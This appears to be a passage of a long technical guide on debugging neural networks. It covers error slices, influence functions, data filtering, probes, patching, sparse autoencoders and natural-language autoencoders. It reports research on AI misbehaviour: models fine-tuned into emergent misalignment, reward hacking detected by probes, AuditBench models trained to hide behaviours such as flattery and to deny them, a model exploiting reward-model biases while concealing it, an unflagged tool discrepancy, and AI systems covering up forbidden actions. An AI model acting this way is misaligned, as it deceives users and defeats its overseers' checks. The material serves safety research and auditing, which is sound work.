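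When no working version is available, the owner of an image classifier can try a few likely corrections to the input, such as swapping the colour channels or rescaling the pixel values. A large jump in accuracy would suggest that the images were being prepared incorrectly.

Small declines are much harder to establish. If a model's score falls from 80% to 77%, a developer needs nearly 3,000 questions for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop by the usual statistical standard. Fewer questions are needed if both versions answer the same ones. Either comparison requires results from before the decline, so a developer who depends on a model should regularly run a fixed set of questions while everything still works.

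## Finding what the failures share and which training data caused them

Once an engineer has ruled out the surrounding software, the next step is to look for what the network's wrong answers have in common. Twenty misclassified photographs of dogs are hard to deal with one by one. If most of them show dogs in fog, the engineer can collect more foggy photographs, test whether the network also fails on other animals in fog, and look for a reason in the training data. Researchers call such a group an error slice, meaning a set of inputs that share a describable property and on which the network does unusually badly. Slice discovery is the automatic search for these groups.

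### Grouping the errors

Most methods first use a network to turn each input into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar inputs. A clustering program groups inputs whose embeddings are close together and picks out the groups with many errors. A person or a language model then looks at some members of each group and writes a description, such as "dogs in fog". Finally, somebody collects fresh examples that fit the description and checks that the network being debugged fails on them more often. This check matters because a description can fit every example that was looked at and still have nothing to do with the errors.

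*Domino* (2022) introduced a version that can also name the groups. It uses embeddings from a network such as CLIP, which learned from images and their captions, so a photograph of a foggy street and the words "a foggy street" get similar numbers. The clustering also uses the mistakes of the network being debugged, so it tends to group images that look alike and that this network got wrong in the same way. The method then names each group with the phrases closest to it. It needs only the answers of the network being debugged, so it also works through an API. Groups in which errors are only slightly more common than elsewhere were still hard to find.

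Jain and colleagues (2023) also used CLIP. According to *CB-SLICE* (2026), which presents a newer method, they looked in each class for a direction in embedding space along which the network's answers go from mostly right to mostly wrong. For cats, this failure direction might run from indoor to outdoor photographs.

Clusters of embeddings are often hard for people to interpret. *FailureAtlas* (2025) attributes this to the way embeddings mix many properties together, so a group may be similar in background, colour and pose at once, and no short description fits. Some newer methods therefore start with descriptions, tagging every image with properties such as "night" or "fog" and then computing the error rate for each combination. In *GH-ESD* (2025), a language model proposes failure patterns for object detectors, and a vision-language model checks them against image regions. *Active Slice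 Discovery in Large Language Models* (2025) instead has a person confirm whether selected examples belong to a group. All of these methods can miss a failure that is rare or absent in the test set.

Another approach is to cluster failures by what happens inside the network. *Supporting Safety Analysis of Deep Neural Networks with Automated Debugging and Repair* (Fahmy, 2023) describes HUDD, which computes a heatmap for each image the network got wrong, showing how much each unit contributed to the output. For one network that estimates the position of a driver's head, a heatmap showed that the mouth had a large influence. HUDD clusters these heatmaps, so it can group images that look different but that the network processed alike. An engineer inspects the groups, and HUDD can also use them to choose images for retraining.

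Fahmy tested such methods on networks from the car industry, in one study by planting known failure scenarios and measuring how well the clusters matched them. Some combinations of methods produced clusters in which, on average, more than 90% of the images came from the same scenario. For rare scenarios, the purest clusters came from the features of VGG16, a general-purpose image network, and didn't require access to the inside of the failing network. Fahmy calls the groups "root cause clusters", but images can share a head position without the position causing the error.

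### Whether the pattern is real

A search through many possible groups will nearly always find some with a high error rate. If an engineer tests 41 properties unrelated to the errors, about two will pass the usual 5% significance test by chance.

*Measurement Under Selection* (Repantis, Gawde and Singh, 2026) introduces JANUS, a procedure for filtering out such accidents. JANUS starts with a fixed list of yes/no properties and compares the error rates of examples with and without each one. It then shuffles the yes/no labels among the examples to create decoys, which have the same group sizes but no real connection to the errors. Suppose 6 of 10 real properties and 5 of 200 decoys show a difference above some threshold. By chance alone, we would expect 10 × 5/200 = 0.25 properties above it, or about 4% of the six. JANUS uses the lowest threshold at which this estimated share is at most 10%.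 It then checks the surviving properties on examples it has not used, where the difference must have the same direction and be at least ten percentage points.

In one test, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model, had to find codes in documents full of linked tables, and got 58 of 160 questions wrong. JANUS confirmed six patterns, but five of them reflected the same finding, that the error rate was 65% when the question needed a long chain of lookups and 7.5% when it didn't. On samples of 150 and 115 questions from two public benchmarks, JANUS confirmed no patterns, although SliceLine, an existing tool, found groups with high error rates in both.

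With so few questions, finding no pattern isn't strong evidence that none exists. In simulations of the two benchmark samples, JANUS confirmed a real difference of 15 percentage points less than 10% of the time. The difference had to be 36 to 47 points for JANUS to confirm it about 80% of the time. Even when there was no real pattern among 41 properties, JANUS confirmed at least one in 8.5% of the simulated audits, compared with 1.4% for Benjamini–Hochberg, a standard correction for testing many things at once. Benjamini–Hochberg is probably the better default, but with either method an engineer needs far more than a hundred examples to establish a moderate pattern.

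### Searching transcripts and provoking failures

Many language models now work as agents, carrying out tasks in many steps by calling tools and reading the results. Their failures are spread over long logs, and keyword searches miss many of them. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) describes a hacking test in which models scored unexpectedly low. Some had refused the task without using any obvious keyword. A language model reading the logs can recognise such refusals. The guide suggests asking it broad questions first and letting it answer "other", with an explanation, so that it can report unforeseen patterns.

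Having a language model read millions of steps is expensive. *Taxi* (Dar, 2026) describes a system that embeds every step, clusters the embeddings, and has a language model name each cluster from a small sample. But a long block of code in a step can affect the clustering even when it has little to do with the behaviour of interest.

*Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) reports one useful clustering of failures and one useless one. The useful one separated 1,666 failed runs of a programming agent into the 44% that were stuck in a loop of edits and the 56% that ended much sooner, nearly always by submitting a wrong solution. The same procedure split 123 failed runs from another dataset into two clusters, one of which contained a single run. The algorithm, k-means, returns as many clusters as the user requests, whether or not the failures fall into groups. Even the useful clusters only describe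 symptoms. An agent may loop because it is bad at editing or because a broken tool keeps rejecting its edits.

Researchers can judge a pattern by comparing it with the outcomes. The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) applied Docent, a tool that uses a language model to flag chosen behaviours, to 2,184 transcripts. It then calculated how often a run failed when a given flag was present. These rates show which behaviours to investigate first, though a behaviour that accompanies failure may not cause it.

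Language models can also write new test cases. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) introduced SURF, a tool that starts from a description of an unwanted behaviour, such as contradicting a user who is right. One language model writes about 360 prompts, each combining up to five properties, such as "the query restricts the format of the answer". The tested model answers, and another language model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for how badly it fits the situation. In the next round, SURF makes more use of the properties of the prompts whose answers scored highest. It runs for up to about 20 rounds.

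Murray and colleagues report that Haiku 4.5, when asked whether 5+8=13, replied that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 5+8=13. When they searched for needless refusals, all 75 final outputs were real violations for GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, but only 1% were for Claude Opus 4.5. These percentages measure how successful the search was, not how often the models fail in ordinary use. To check that the failures weren't flukes, the group reworded each prompt 20 times and sampled 100 answers to every version. For most behaviours, the models still failed in tens of percent of cases.

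### One case from cluster to cause

ChatGPT's overuse of the word "goblin" shows how a pattern can lead to its cause. Use of the word rose by 175% after the release of GPT-5.1, which didn't seem alarming. It rose further with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI looked at where the mentions came from. The "Nerdy" personality accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions, so the word appeared about 78 times as often per response with that personality as without it.

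A prompt asking for playful language could explain part of this, but not why the habit grew from one model to the next. OpenAI used Codex to compare reinforcement learning outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with other outputs for the same task. The scoring rule for the Nerdy personality gave higher scores to the outputs with these words in 76.2% of the datasets. Because each comparison was within a single task, differences between tasks could not explain the higher scores.

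OpenAI still had to explain why goblins also appeared without the Nerdy prompt. It tracked mentions during training with and without the prompt and found that they rose by nearly the same proportion. It also found many mentions of goblins in the examples used to fine-tune GPT-5.5. Some of that data came from earlier models' outputs, so later models could learn the pattern from them. The same search found raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, but most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

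The evidence fits together well, but OpenAI doesn't report training the same model again without the scoring rule, which would have been the most direct test. The investigation was also easier than most, because the symptom was a single word that a program could count.

### How influence functions trace an answer to training data

When there is no such word to search for, an engineer wants to know which training examples made a particular answer more likely. The direct way is to remove one example, train again and compare, but nobody can do this for millions of examples. An influence function uses the finished network to estimate how removing an example would change the answer, without retraining.

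Suppose that one training example counts slightly more than before. The weights that give the lowest training loss shift a little, and so does the loss on a test example. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, derive the rate of this change, which for a test example is:

influence = −∇L(test)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(train)

- ∇L(train) is the gradient of the loss on the training example. It gives the direction in which that example pushes each weight.
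- H, the Hessian, contains the second derivatives of the average training loss. They measure how quickly the gradient changes as the weights move. Multiplying by its inverse, H⁻¹, turns the push into an estimated movement of the weights. Where the loss curves steeply, the rest of the training data holds the weights in place and they move little.
- ∇L(test)ᵀ translates the movement into a change in the loss on the test example.

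In a network with two weights, the training gradient might be (2, 2), the test gradient (1, 1), and the curvature 10 for the first weight and 1 for the second. Dividing the training gradient by the curvature gives (0.2, 2), so the influence is −(0.2 × 1 + 2 × 1) = −2.2. The negative value means that counting the training example more heavily would lower the test loss. If the test example is an unwanted answer, the training examples with the most negative values are the most likely to have caused it. Some papers leave out the minus sign because they estimate the effect of removing an example.

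H has a row and a column for every weight. For a model with 7 billion weights, that makes 49 quintillion entries, far too many to store or invert. The formula also assumes that training has reached a true minimum of the loss, and Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, point out that this is rarely the case. Practical methods therefore approximate H or do without it:

| Method | How it ranks training examples |
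|---|---|
| K-FAC and EK-FAC | By the formula, with H approximated layer by layer as products of smaller matrices |
| TrackStar | By the formula, with H estimated from correlations between gradients |
| Gradient similarity | By how closely the two gradients align, without H |
| Probe | By how closely an example's activations match a direction for the behaviour |
| Language-model judge | By having a language model read and score every example |
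| Keyword search (BM25) | By words shared with the test example |

Many of these methods also compress the gradients, because storing a full gradient for every training example would take too much space.

### Whether the top-ranked examples are the right ones

Sindlinger and colleagues tested this by training small language models twice, once on a full collection of text and once without the sentences that showed a certain grammatical pattern or linked the two halves of a fact. They kept the cases that only the model trained on the full text had learned. A good method should rank the removed sentences highly for these cases.

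The results varied a lot. In the best case, 86% of the ten top-ranked sentences contained the grammatical pattern. For reflexives such as "himself", the best influence method reached 30%, while a keyword search scored 100%. For facts, influence methods reached at most 35%. When the model had learned a fact from Wikipedia, such as that Paris is the capital of France, 66% of the top-ranked sentences mentioned only one of the two names and 19% mentioned both.

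A training sentence can help a model learn a pattern that the sentence itself doesn't contain. For example, "The boy hurt his knee" may teach a model something about "the boy hurt himself". So an engineer who reads the ten top-ranked sentences and sees no connection can't easily tell whether they are indirect evidence or the method made a mistake.

### Whether removing or changing the data removes the behaviour

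In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) studied emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on one kind of harmful answer starts giving harmful answers on unrelated subjects. They fine-tuned a model on 5,900 pieces of bad career advice, after which about 45% of its answers to the test questions were misaligned. Removing the 20% of examples with the most influence and training again lowered this to about 40%, while removing a random 20% changed little. Removing the 20% with the least influence raised the rate to almost 55%. The group repeated each experiment with 12 different random settings, so ranking examples by influence is clearly informative, but removing the most influential ones is a weak repair because it lowered the rate by only about five points.

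Rosser and Lee, in *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, ran a test with a known answer. They fine-tuned a model on 6,000 examples of risky financial advice mixed with 6,000 harmless conversations. Each method then chose 6,000 examples to remove:

| Method | Bad examples among the 6,000 removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | – | 18.7% |
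| Random choice | 3,019 | 13.9% |
| EK-FAC | 4,249 | 12.2% |
| Change in activations | 4,058 | 6.1% |
| Probe | 4,583 | 2.7% |
| Language-model judge | 5,837 | 0% |

EK-FAC did little better than chance here, while the judge removed nearly all the bad examples. The judge's task was easy because risky advice looks bad to any reader.

The same methods mostly failed on behaviours that nobody had planted. Rosser and Lee fine-tuned OLMo 3, a model with public training data, on 25,000 ordinary examples and examined seven habits, including using bold text and telling users that their feelings are valid. Removing the 10% of examples that the methods ranked highest generally reduced a habit no more than removing a random 10%, except for refusing harmful requests. About 0.2% of the examples contained phrases like "your feelings are valid", but removing the top-ranked 10% didn't make the model say such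 things less often. Deleting every bold marker from the data didn't reduce bold text in the answers either.

Rosser and Lee's best guess is that the model had already learned most of these habits in an earlier stage of training, and that fine-tuning of almost any kind brings them out together by making the model behave like an assistant. This fits their finding that all seven habits except refusal became more common when they trained the model only on coding problems. It is also possible that thousands of examples each contribute a little. In either case, some examples will still rank highest, but removing them achieves almost nothing. The experiment imitated the real fine-tuning with only 1% of the data, so a full-sized one could turn out differently.

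Rewriting training examples can change a model's behaviour even when deleting them has little effect. Luo and colleagues selected 2.5% of the fine-tuning data of four models by its influence on whether the models decline unanswerable questions. Deleting these examples or doubling their weight had weak effects, sometimes in the wrong direction. Replacing their answers with ones that declined made the models decline more often, and had a larger effect than doing the same to an equal number of random examples. This shows that influence can help identify which examples to change, but it doesn't show that the old answers caused the behaviour, because the new ones teach something new. Rewriting can also lead to needless refusals. When the group used it to strengthen refusals of harmful requests, the score on a test for needless refusals worsened from 0.516 to 0.252.

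Removal worked much better in a case from Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution*. OLMo 2 7B had learned to comply with harmful requests that came with a formatting instruction, such as a word limit. An earlier version had refused them, before the model trained on 378,000 pairs of answers, each with one marked as preferred. Goodfire computed how activations differed between the later model's answers and the earlier version's, then ranked the pairs by how closely the activation difference between their preferred and rejected answers matched.

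In many of the top-ranked pairs, the preferred answer complied with a harmful request and the rejected one refused. Removing 30,000 pairs and training again reduced the behaviour by 63%, and swapping their labels reduced it by 78%, with a small loss in mathematics performance. Twenty language models had written all the answers, and leaving out the data from the four worst models reduced the behaviour by 84%. Ranking the whole dataset cost about $30 with the probe, $320 with a gradient method and $500 with a language-model judge.

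The result probably differs from Rosser and Lee's because these pairs taught the behaviour directly. An engineer who has the version from before the suspected training stage can first test it for the same behaviour. If the behaviour is already there, filtering the later data is unlikely to remove it. The engineer also needs to compare any removal with a random removal of the same size, because training on less data can itself weaken a behaviour. In Rosser and Lee's planted test, random removal alone lowered the rate of misaligned answers by a quarter.

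## Locating the cause inside the network

Searching the training data doesn't always lead to a cause. An engineer may have only the finished weights, or so many examples may have taught the behaviour that removing some of them changes little. The alternative is to examine the network's activations between the input and the answer. Researchers call this interpretability.

Inspecting a network's internals can support three different claims. Suppose a classifier mistakes dogs in fog for wolves, and an engineer finds a unit that responds to fog.

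- The unit *correlates* with the failure if it is more active when the network makes the mistake.
- It *causes* the failure if changing its activation, and nothing else, changes the answer.
- It is the *right place to repair* if a lasting change there corrects the foggy dogs and leaves other answers as they were.

The unit may respond to fog without affecting the answer, so its response isn't enough to show that it causes the mistake. Even if it does cause the mistake, it may also help the network recognise polar bears in snow, in which case switching it off would replace one failure with another.

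### Heatmaps

A heatmap method takes a network, one input and one possible answer, and gives every pixel or word a number for its influence on that answer. The simplest version uses the gradient, which here measures how quickly the answer's score would change if a pixel changed slightly. Another version, layer-wise relevance propagation, starts with the score and divides it among the units of each earlier layer. Each unit's share, called its relevance, is proportional to what it contributed to the next unit's total (Hashemifar, Parsa and Kalaee, 2023, *Path Analysis for Effective Fault Localization in Deep Neural Networks*). If a unit with a relevance of 10 received 3 from one unit and 1 from another, those two get 7.5 and 2.5. The total relevance stays the same in every layer, down to the pixels.

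When a network misclassifies a dog as a wolf, a heatmap may highlight the snow behind the dog. The heatmap doesn't show whether the snow's colour, texture or brightness mattered, or whether the network would have classified the dog correctly without the snow.

Nobody knows which pixels a heatmap of a real failure should highlight, so researchers test heatmaps on faults they have planted. *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo et al., 2020) used four: a misleading background in the training images, wrong training labels, weights reset to random values, and test images unlike the training ones. The heatmaps could reveal the misleading background but did not clearly separate mislabelled training examples from normal ones.

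The test is easier than real debugging because somebody who already suspects the background knows where to look. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo and colleagues (2022) tested three kinds of explanation, including heatmaps and rankings of training examples, for cases where the user doesn't know which misleading signal the network relies on. All three were ineffective, especially when the signal was hard to see in the image, such as blur. Some explanations also pointed to a misleading signal in networks that didn't use one, which could lead an engineer to spend a lot of time correcting a fault that doesn't exist.

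*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is less pessimistic and argues that some explanations may reveal unknown signals. It compares the explanations of networks that rely on a misleading signal with those of networks that don't. It also notes that researchers have no agreed way to compare explanation methods, so the disagreement is hard to settle. *Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness* (2023) uses another planted fault to check whether tests done beforehand can show which heatmap method to trust. Such tests would help an engineer choose a method, but not recognise an unexpected signal in the picture.

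### Suspicious units and probes

In ordinary software, debugging tools can rank lines of code by how much more often they run in failed tests than in passed ones. Hashemifar and colleagues apply this idea to the units of a network. They start with the activations behind many right and wrong answers, and get a ranking of units. One of the formulas they use, called Tarantula, is:

suspiciousness = F / (F + P)

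F is the share of wrong answers for which the unit was active, and P is the corresponding share of right answers. A unit scores 0.8 if it is active for 80% of the wrong answers and 20% of the right ones, and 0.5 if the two shares are equal.

Hashemifar and colleagues also link suspicious units in successive layers into paths, because a bad value in one unit affects the units after it. On small image datasets, they report a "fault detection rate" of 96.75%, against 89.90% for DeepFault, an earlier method that scores units one by one. This rate measures how well the suspicious units helped them create new images that the network gets wrong, and doesn't compare the units with a known fault. Almost any image classifier fails on suitably altered images, so a high rate is weak evidence that these units caused the original mistakes.

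A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a label from many of a network's activations at once. It is trained on inputs that people have labelled, for instance as foggy or clear, and then scores each new input. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) describes probes for reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high score by cheating instead of doing the task. The company found a clear internal signal that accompanies this behaviour, and says its probes can detect it in real time.

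Probes work well as alarms, because an alarm needs only a reliable correlation, but they are less useful for finding causes. A probe can pick up information that the network computes but never uses, and the signal it detects may be a consequence of the cheating rather than its cause. A probe also finds only what its labels describe, so somebody has to suspect the right thing first.

### Activation patching

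To test for a cause, a researcher has to change something inside the network and see whether the answer changes. Activation patching does this by copying activations from one run into another:

1. Choose two inputs that are as alike as possible, one that the network gets right and one that it gets wrong. For example, take a clear photograph of a dog and add artificial fog to a copy.
2. Run the network on the clear photograph and save its activations.
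3. Run it on the foggy photograph, but overwrite the activations of one component, such as a group of units, with the saved ones. The rest of the network computes as usual.
4. Measure how far the answer has moved towards the good one, then repeat this for other components and other pairs.

A common measure of the effect has the same form as recovery:

effect = (patched − bad) / (good − bad)

Each term can be the score for "dog" minus the score for "wolf". Suppose this difference is 4 for the clear photograph and −2 for the foggy one. If patching one group of units raises it from −2 to 2.5, the effect is 4.5/6, or 75%. If another group raises it only to −1.4, the effect is 0.6/6, or 10%. Most of fog's effect on this answer therefore passes through the first group.

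Restoring the right answer by copying activations from a good run is much better evidence than a correlation, but it doesn't show which weights are at fault. Suppose the fog mainly disrupts the first layer. Copying all the activations of the third layer would restore the answer completely, even if that layer's own weights were fine, because everything after it would be the same as in the good run.

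A small effect can also mislead, because if two groups of units carry the same information, patching either one alone may have no effect. Similarly, undoing one of the two faults planted in the weights of Faro and colleagues' digit classifier recovered almost no accuracy. The choice of inputs also matters, since comparing two photographs that differ only in fog can't show why the network fails on dark ones. Researchers have used language models to test a separate question, whether a large effect predicts the best place to edit.

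### Sparse autoencoders and attribution graphs

A language model has too many units for an engineer to patch every one and guess what it does, and units have also seemed hard to interpret. In an early image network, one unit responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to separate such mixtures. It turns a list of activations into a much longer list in which nearly all the entries are zero, and is trained to rebuild the original from it. Each entry, called a feature, corresponds to a direction in the activations. A person or a language model names each feature based on the texts that activate it most.

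An engineer who feeds the activations for a bad answer into the autoencoder gets a short list of active features, such as "AI regulation". The feature names are only interpretations, and the autoencoder may have no feature for a concept that was rare in its own training data. *Methodological disaster zone*, a commentary on a Stanford website, recounts the common objections that training these autoencoders is more art than science and that they do worse than simple methods on the AxBench benchmark.

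Sparse autoencoder features can still reveal faults that nobody planted. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) used them to search the post-training data of Tulu 3, a language model, for misleading patterns. The search showed that the model had learned to write "I hope it is correct" when mathematics questions came in a particular format. The pattern in the data is a correlation between questions and answers, but anyone can test its effect on the model by changing the format and seeing whether the phrase disappears.

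To find out which features contribute to an answer, a researcher can replace a feature's activation with its average over many prompts and see whether the answer becomes less likely. This works like patching but doesn't need a matching good input. With 2 million features, though, it would take 2 million runs. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, therefore use a standard approximation called attribution:

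change in loss ≈ −gradient × (activation − average activation)

The loss in this formula is low when the answer is likely. Suppose a feature's activation is 3, its average is 1 and the gradient is −0.5. The estimate is 0.5 × 2 = 1, so replacing the activation with its average should raise the loss by about 1 and make the answer about 2.7 times less likely. One backward pass gives the gradients for all the features. The estimate is poor if the gradient changes a lot between the average and the actual activation.

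A feature gets a high score only if it has both a large gradient and an unusual activation. If only its gradient is large, increasing its activation could produce the answer, but the feature contributed little this time.

An attribution graph uses such estimates to show which features lead to an answer and where in the text they come from. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) gives an example from pre-release tests of Claude Opus 4.6. The model had to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool. The right answer was 491, but the testers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and did not mention the discrepancy.

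In the graph, a feature for "ends in 91" was already active while the model processed the question. It influenced the final answer more strongly than an "ends in 92" feature from the tool's output. So the model had worked out the answer before calling the tool and then relied mainly on its own result.

This precalculated answer is a cause of what the model wrote, but it would be a bad place to make a repair. The calculation was correct, and weakening it would make the model more likely to repeat the tool's mistake. The testers objected that the model did not mention the disagreement, so a repair would have to change that.

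### Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning

If a model behaved well before fine-tuning and badly after it, researchers can run both versions on the same text and list the features whose activations changed most. OpenAI used this approach to study emergent misalignment. Its researchers then tested the listed features by steering, which means adding a feature's direction to the model's activations, or subtracting it from them, as it generates text. Another language model graded the outputs.

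Most of that work looked for features that had become stronger. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* instead looked at features that had become weaker after fine-tuning on bad advice. Several were related to being a helpful assistant, and steering showed that they contributed to good behaviour. Searching only for new, harmful features would have missed this part of the explanation.

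The comparison requires both versions of the model, and the features that change most don't necessarily cause the failure. In December 2025, Dupre la Tour and Mossing tested whether attribution identifies causes more reliably. They took a model that had become broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on inaccurate health information and collected 35 pairs of answers, each with a misaligned and an acceptable answer to the same prompt. For every feature, they averaged the difference in attribution between the two answers across all pairs. This emphasizes what distinguishes the misaligned answers from the acceptable ones over what they have in common.

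They kept the 100 features with the largest difference and tested each by steering in both directions, suppressing it in the misaligned model and strengthening it in a separate model that behaved well. Steering changed the models' behaviour for more of these features than for the 100 features whose activations had changed most, and the average change was larger. Both results held in a second experiment, which used 148 pairs of answers from a model that sometimes agreed with users' beliefs when it shouldn't.

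The same feature, which Dupre la Tour and Mossing call "provocative", ranked first in both experiments. Strengthening it in a well-behaved model increased misalignment by 53% and unwanted agreement by 40%, more than any other feature tested. The words most closely tied to it include "outrage", "unacceptable" and "evil", and steering with it made the model's answers aggressive and inflammatory.

Steering shows that the feature can cause both behaviours, and attribution suggests that it did contribute to the bad answers in the experiments. But the texts that activate it most are ordinary political arguments, so removing it permanently might damage the model's writing about politics. A repair would need testing on that subject as well.

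### Translating activations into text

A sparse autoencoder can describe an activation only with the features it has learned. A natural language autoencoder, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced in May 2026, describes it in ordinary prose instead. It consists of two language models that start as copies of the model under study. The first receives the activations at one token and writes a few short paragraphs about them. The second reads only this text and tries to rebuild the activations. Training rewards the first model for descriptions that make the rebuilt activations more accurate.

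The researchers measure accuracy on a scale where 0 is no better than always guessing the average activations and 1 is perfect. The versions in the paper scored 0.6 to 0.8. A description can score well without being true or even readable. In early experiments, some descriptions became garbled while the score kept rising. First training both models on ordinary summaries mostly prevented this.

The method helped explain why early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. In one conversation where the model answered in Russian, the prompt mentioned vodka. The descriptions mentioned Russian before that word appeared, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne", so the word alone did not explain the switch. In five conversations with five different languages, the descriptions mentioned the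 eventual language long before the model started writing in it, and hardly ever mentioned other foreign languages.

This led the researchers to suspect faulty fine-tuning examples in which somebody had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in its original language. They searched the data and found such examples. Training again without them would test the explanation more directly, but finding them confirmed a specific prediction that followed from it.

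Individual statements in the descriptions are often false. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a source that the text didn't mention. Statements were more often right when they concerned the general subject rather than specific details, or when they recurred over several neighbouring tokens. The researchers could check these statements only because they had the original text. A description of what the model intends or suspects is much harder to check, since it could be a guess by the model that wrote it.

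Even a correct description of a model's activations doesn't show that the model uses the described information at that point. When Opus 4.6 completed a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", it chose "rabbit" for the rhyme. The description of its activations at the end of the first line already mentioned rabbits. To test whether the model used this information, researchers changed the description to mention a mouse, converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activations. This changed the rhyme about half the time, though some of the new lines were odd.

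Patching was less successful on Opus 4.6, where replacing the activations at that token with those rebuilt from the edited description had no effect. It worked on an older model, Haiku 3.5, in a layer where earlier research had located rhyme planning. Patching may have failed on Opus 4.6 because that model plans its rhymes mainly in another layer or spreads the plan over several tokens.

Another limitation is that each description takes about 500 tokens, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to describe every token of a conversation longer than about 10,000 tokens. An engineer has to decide which parts to examine and might miss the important one. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a simpler tool, the J++ lens, which multiplies a layer's activations by a single matrix to read out the concepts they represent. It doesn't produce full sentences,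 and the results are still preliminary.

### Whether the tools do better than plain prompting

A successful case doesn't show that interpretability was necessary, because an engineer might have found the same fault by asking the model many questions. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 56 versions of the language model Llama 3.3 70B. Each version had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, favouring Russia's interests in discussions of policy, or writing programs that only appear to solve impossible problems, and was trained not to admit it.

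An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 then investigated each model. It could always chat with the model, and in most runs it had one other tool. At the end it made ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if one of them was right. The group repeated this 16 times for each combination of model and tool.

| Tool in addition to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Another language model writes texts for the tested model to continue | 58.0% |
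| Another language model sets up prompts in which the tested model writes the user's messages | 53.2% |
| Another language model writes openings for the tested model's answers | 51.6% |
| The same three techniques without help from another model | 34.5–35.0% |
| Reports from Petri, an automated tester | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools were ways of prompting. Tools that read or change activations helped only with the easier models. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had received the weaker of two kinds of training against confessing. On models with the stronger training, they lowered it by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points. Sparse autoencoders added little for any type of model.

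Some useful results don't show up in the averages. One group of models was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific laws. In one of these models, the agent found this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder, which listed features for regulation and criticism of governments. But the agent found it in 15 of 16 runs when another language model wrote openings for the answers.

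Sheshadri and colleagues also looked at why the agent often failed to use good evidence. For a model that cheated on programming problems, the autoencoder listed features for the input and output formats of programming competitions. The agent asked general questions about puzzles and code but never tested for cheating. Steering towards honesty made models confess to faults they didn't have, so the agent wasted time on false leads. Better agents may use the same evidence more effectively.

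The test has two limits that matter for debugging. The agent had to discover what was wrong, whereas an engineer usually starts with a known failure and wants its cause. A tool that is bad at discovering failures could still be good at finding their causes. The group also created the behaviours by fine-tuning on a narrow subject, which may leave clearer traces in the activations than a fault that develops during ordinary training.

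Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran a test that comes closer to finding a cause. They used a version of Haiku 3.5 trained on fictional documents about the biases of reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during reinforcement learning. Further training had taught it to exploit these biases, for example by adding chocolate to recipes, and to hide this. To succeed, an agent had to discover that the model knew about these biases and was acting on them, rather than just notice the chocolate.

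Agents given descriptions of activations could find this cause without seeing any training data. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help. They had features for individual biases, such as chocolate in recipes, but not for what the biases had in common. The choice of layer mattered, because descriptions from a later layer named specific biases but not the general idea.

When agents could search only the initial training data, which contained the fictional documents, keyword searches worked well and the descriptions added nothing. Agents with access to all the training data did worse, because they mainly searched the later stages. An engineer who has the data should therefore search all of it, including the early stages, before generating descriptions of activations. The planted cause was also easy to describe in words, which might not be true of a wrongly ordered block of weights.

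### From complete explanations to practical tools

The large laboratories have adjusted their aims in response to results like these. Anthropic's interpretability team used to work mainly towards a full account of how networks operate. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Lindsey explained that the team now concentrates on research that can help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. A full account has proved difficult, while translating activations into text is proving easier. Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools, but the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

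The change came partly because newer models solve more problems without writing down their reasoning, so reading their outputs reveals less about why they fail. Lindsey also mentions incidents in which AI systems attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators need to know what led to a particular action and can't wait for a theory of the whole network. Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar change a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

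Not everyone has become more pessimistic about full explanations. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an informal essay from Goodfire, Cammarata argues that a network's own units are mostly understandable and that researchers misread the early evidence against this. Much of that evidence came from the image network InceptionV1, where almost no units in the last layer were easy to interpret. When the design was given ordinary improvements, with the same size and training data, 99% to 100% of the units in that layer were easy to interpret. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) report that units in language models are also predictable and have short descriptions.

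Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis. If it is right, engineers could examine a network directly, without training an autoencoder that may leave out the relevant feature. They would still have to change a unit's activation to learn whether that unit causes a failure, and test any permanent change on other inputs before calling it a repair.

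## Fixes that need no located fault

Developers often have to stop a failure before anyone knows its cause. They usually return to an earlier version of the model, change its instructions, filter its inputs or outputs, or train it further. The first three can take effect within hours or days. Further training is slower, but it is the only option that can correct the failing version's weights.

### Returning to an earlier version

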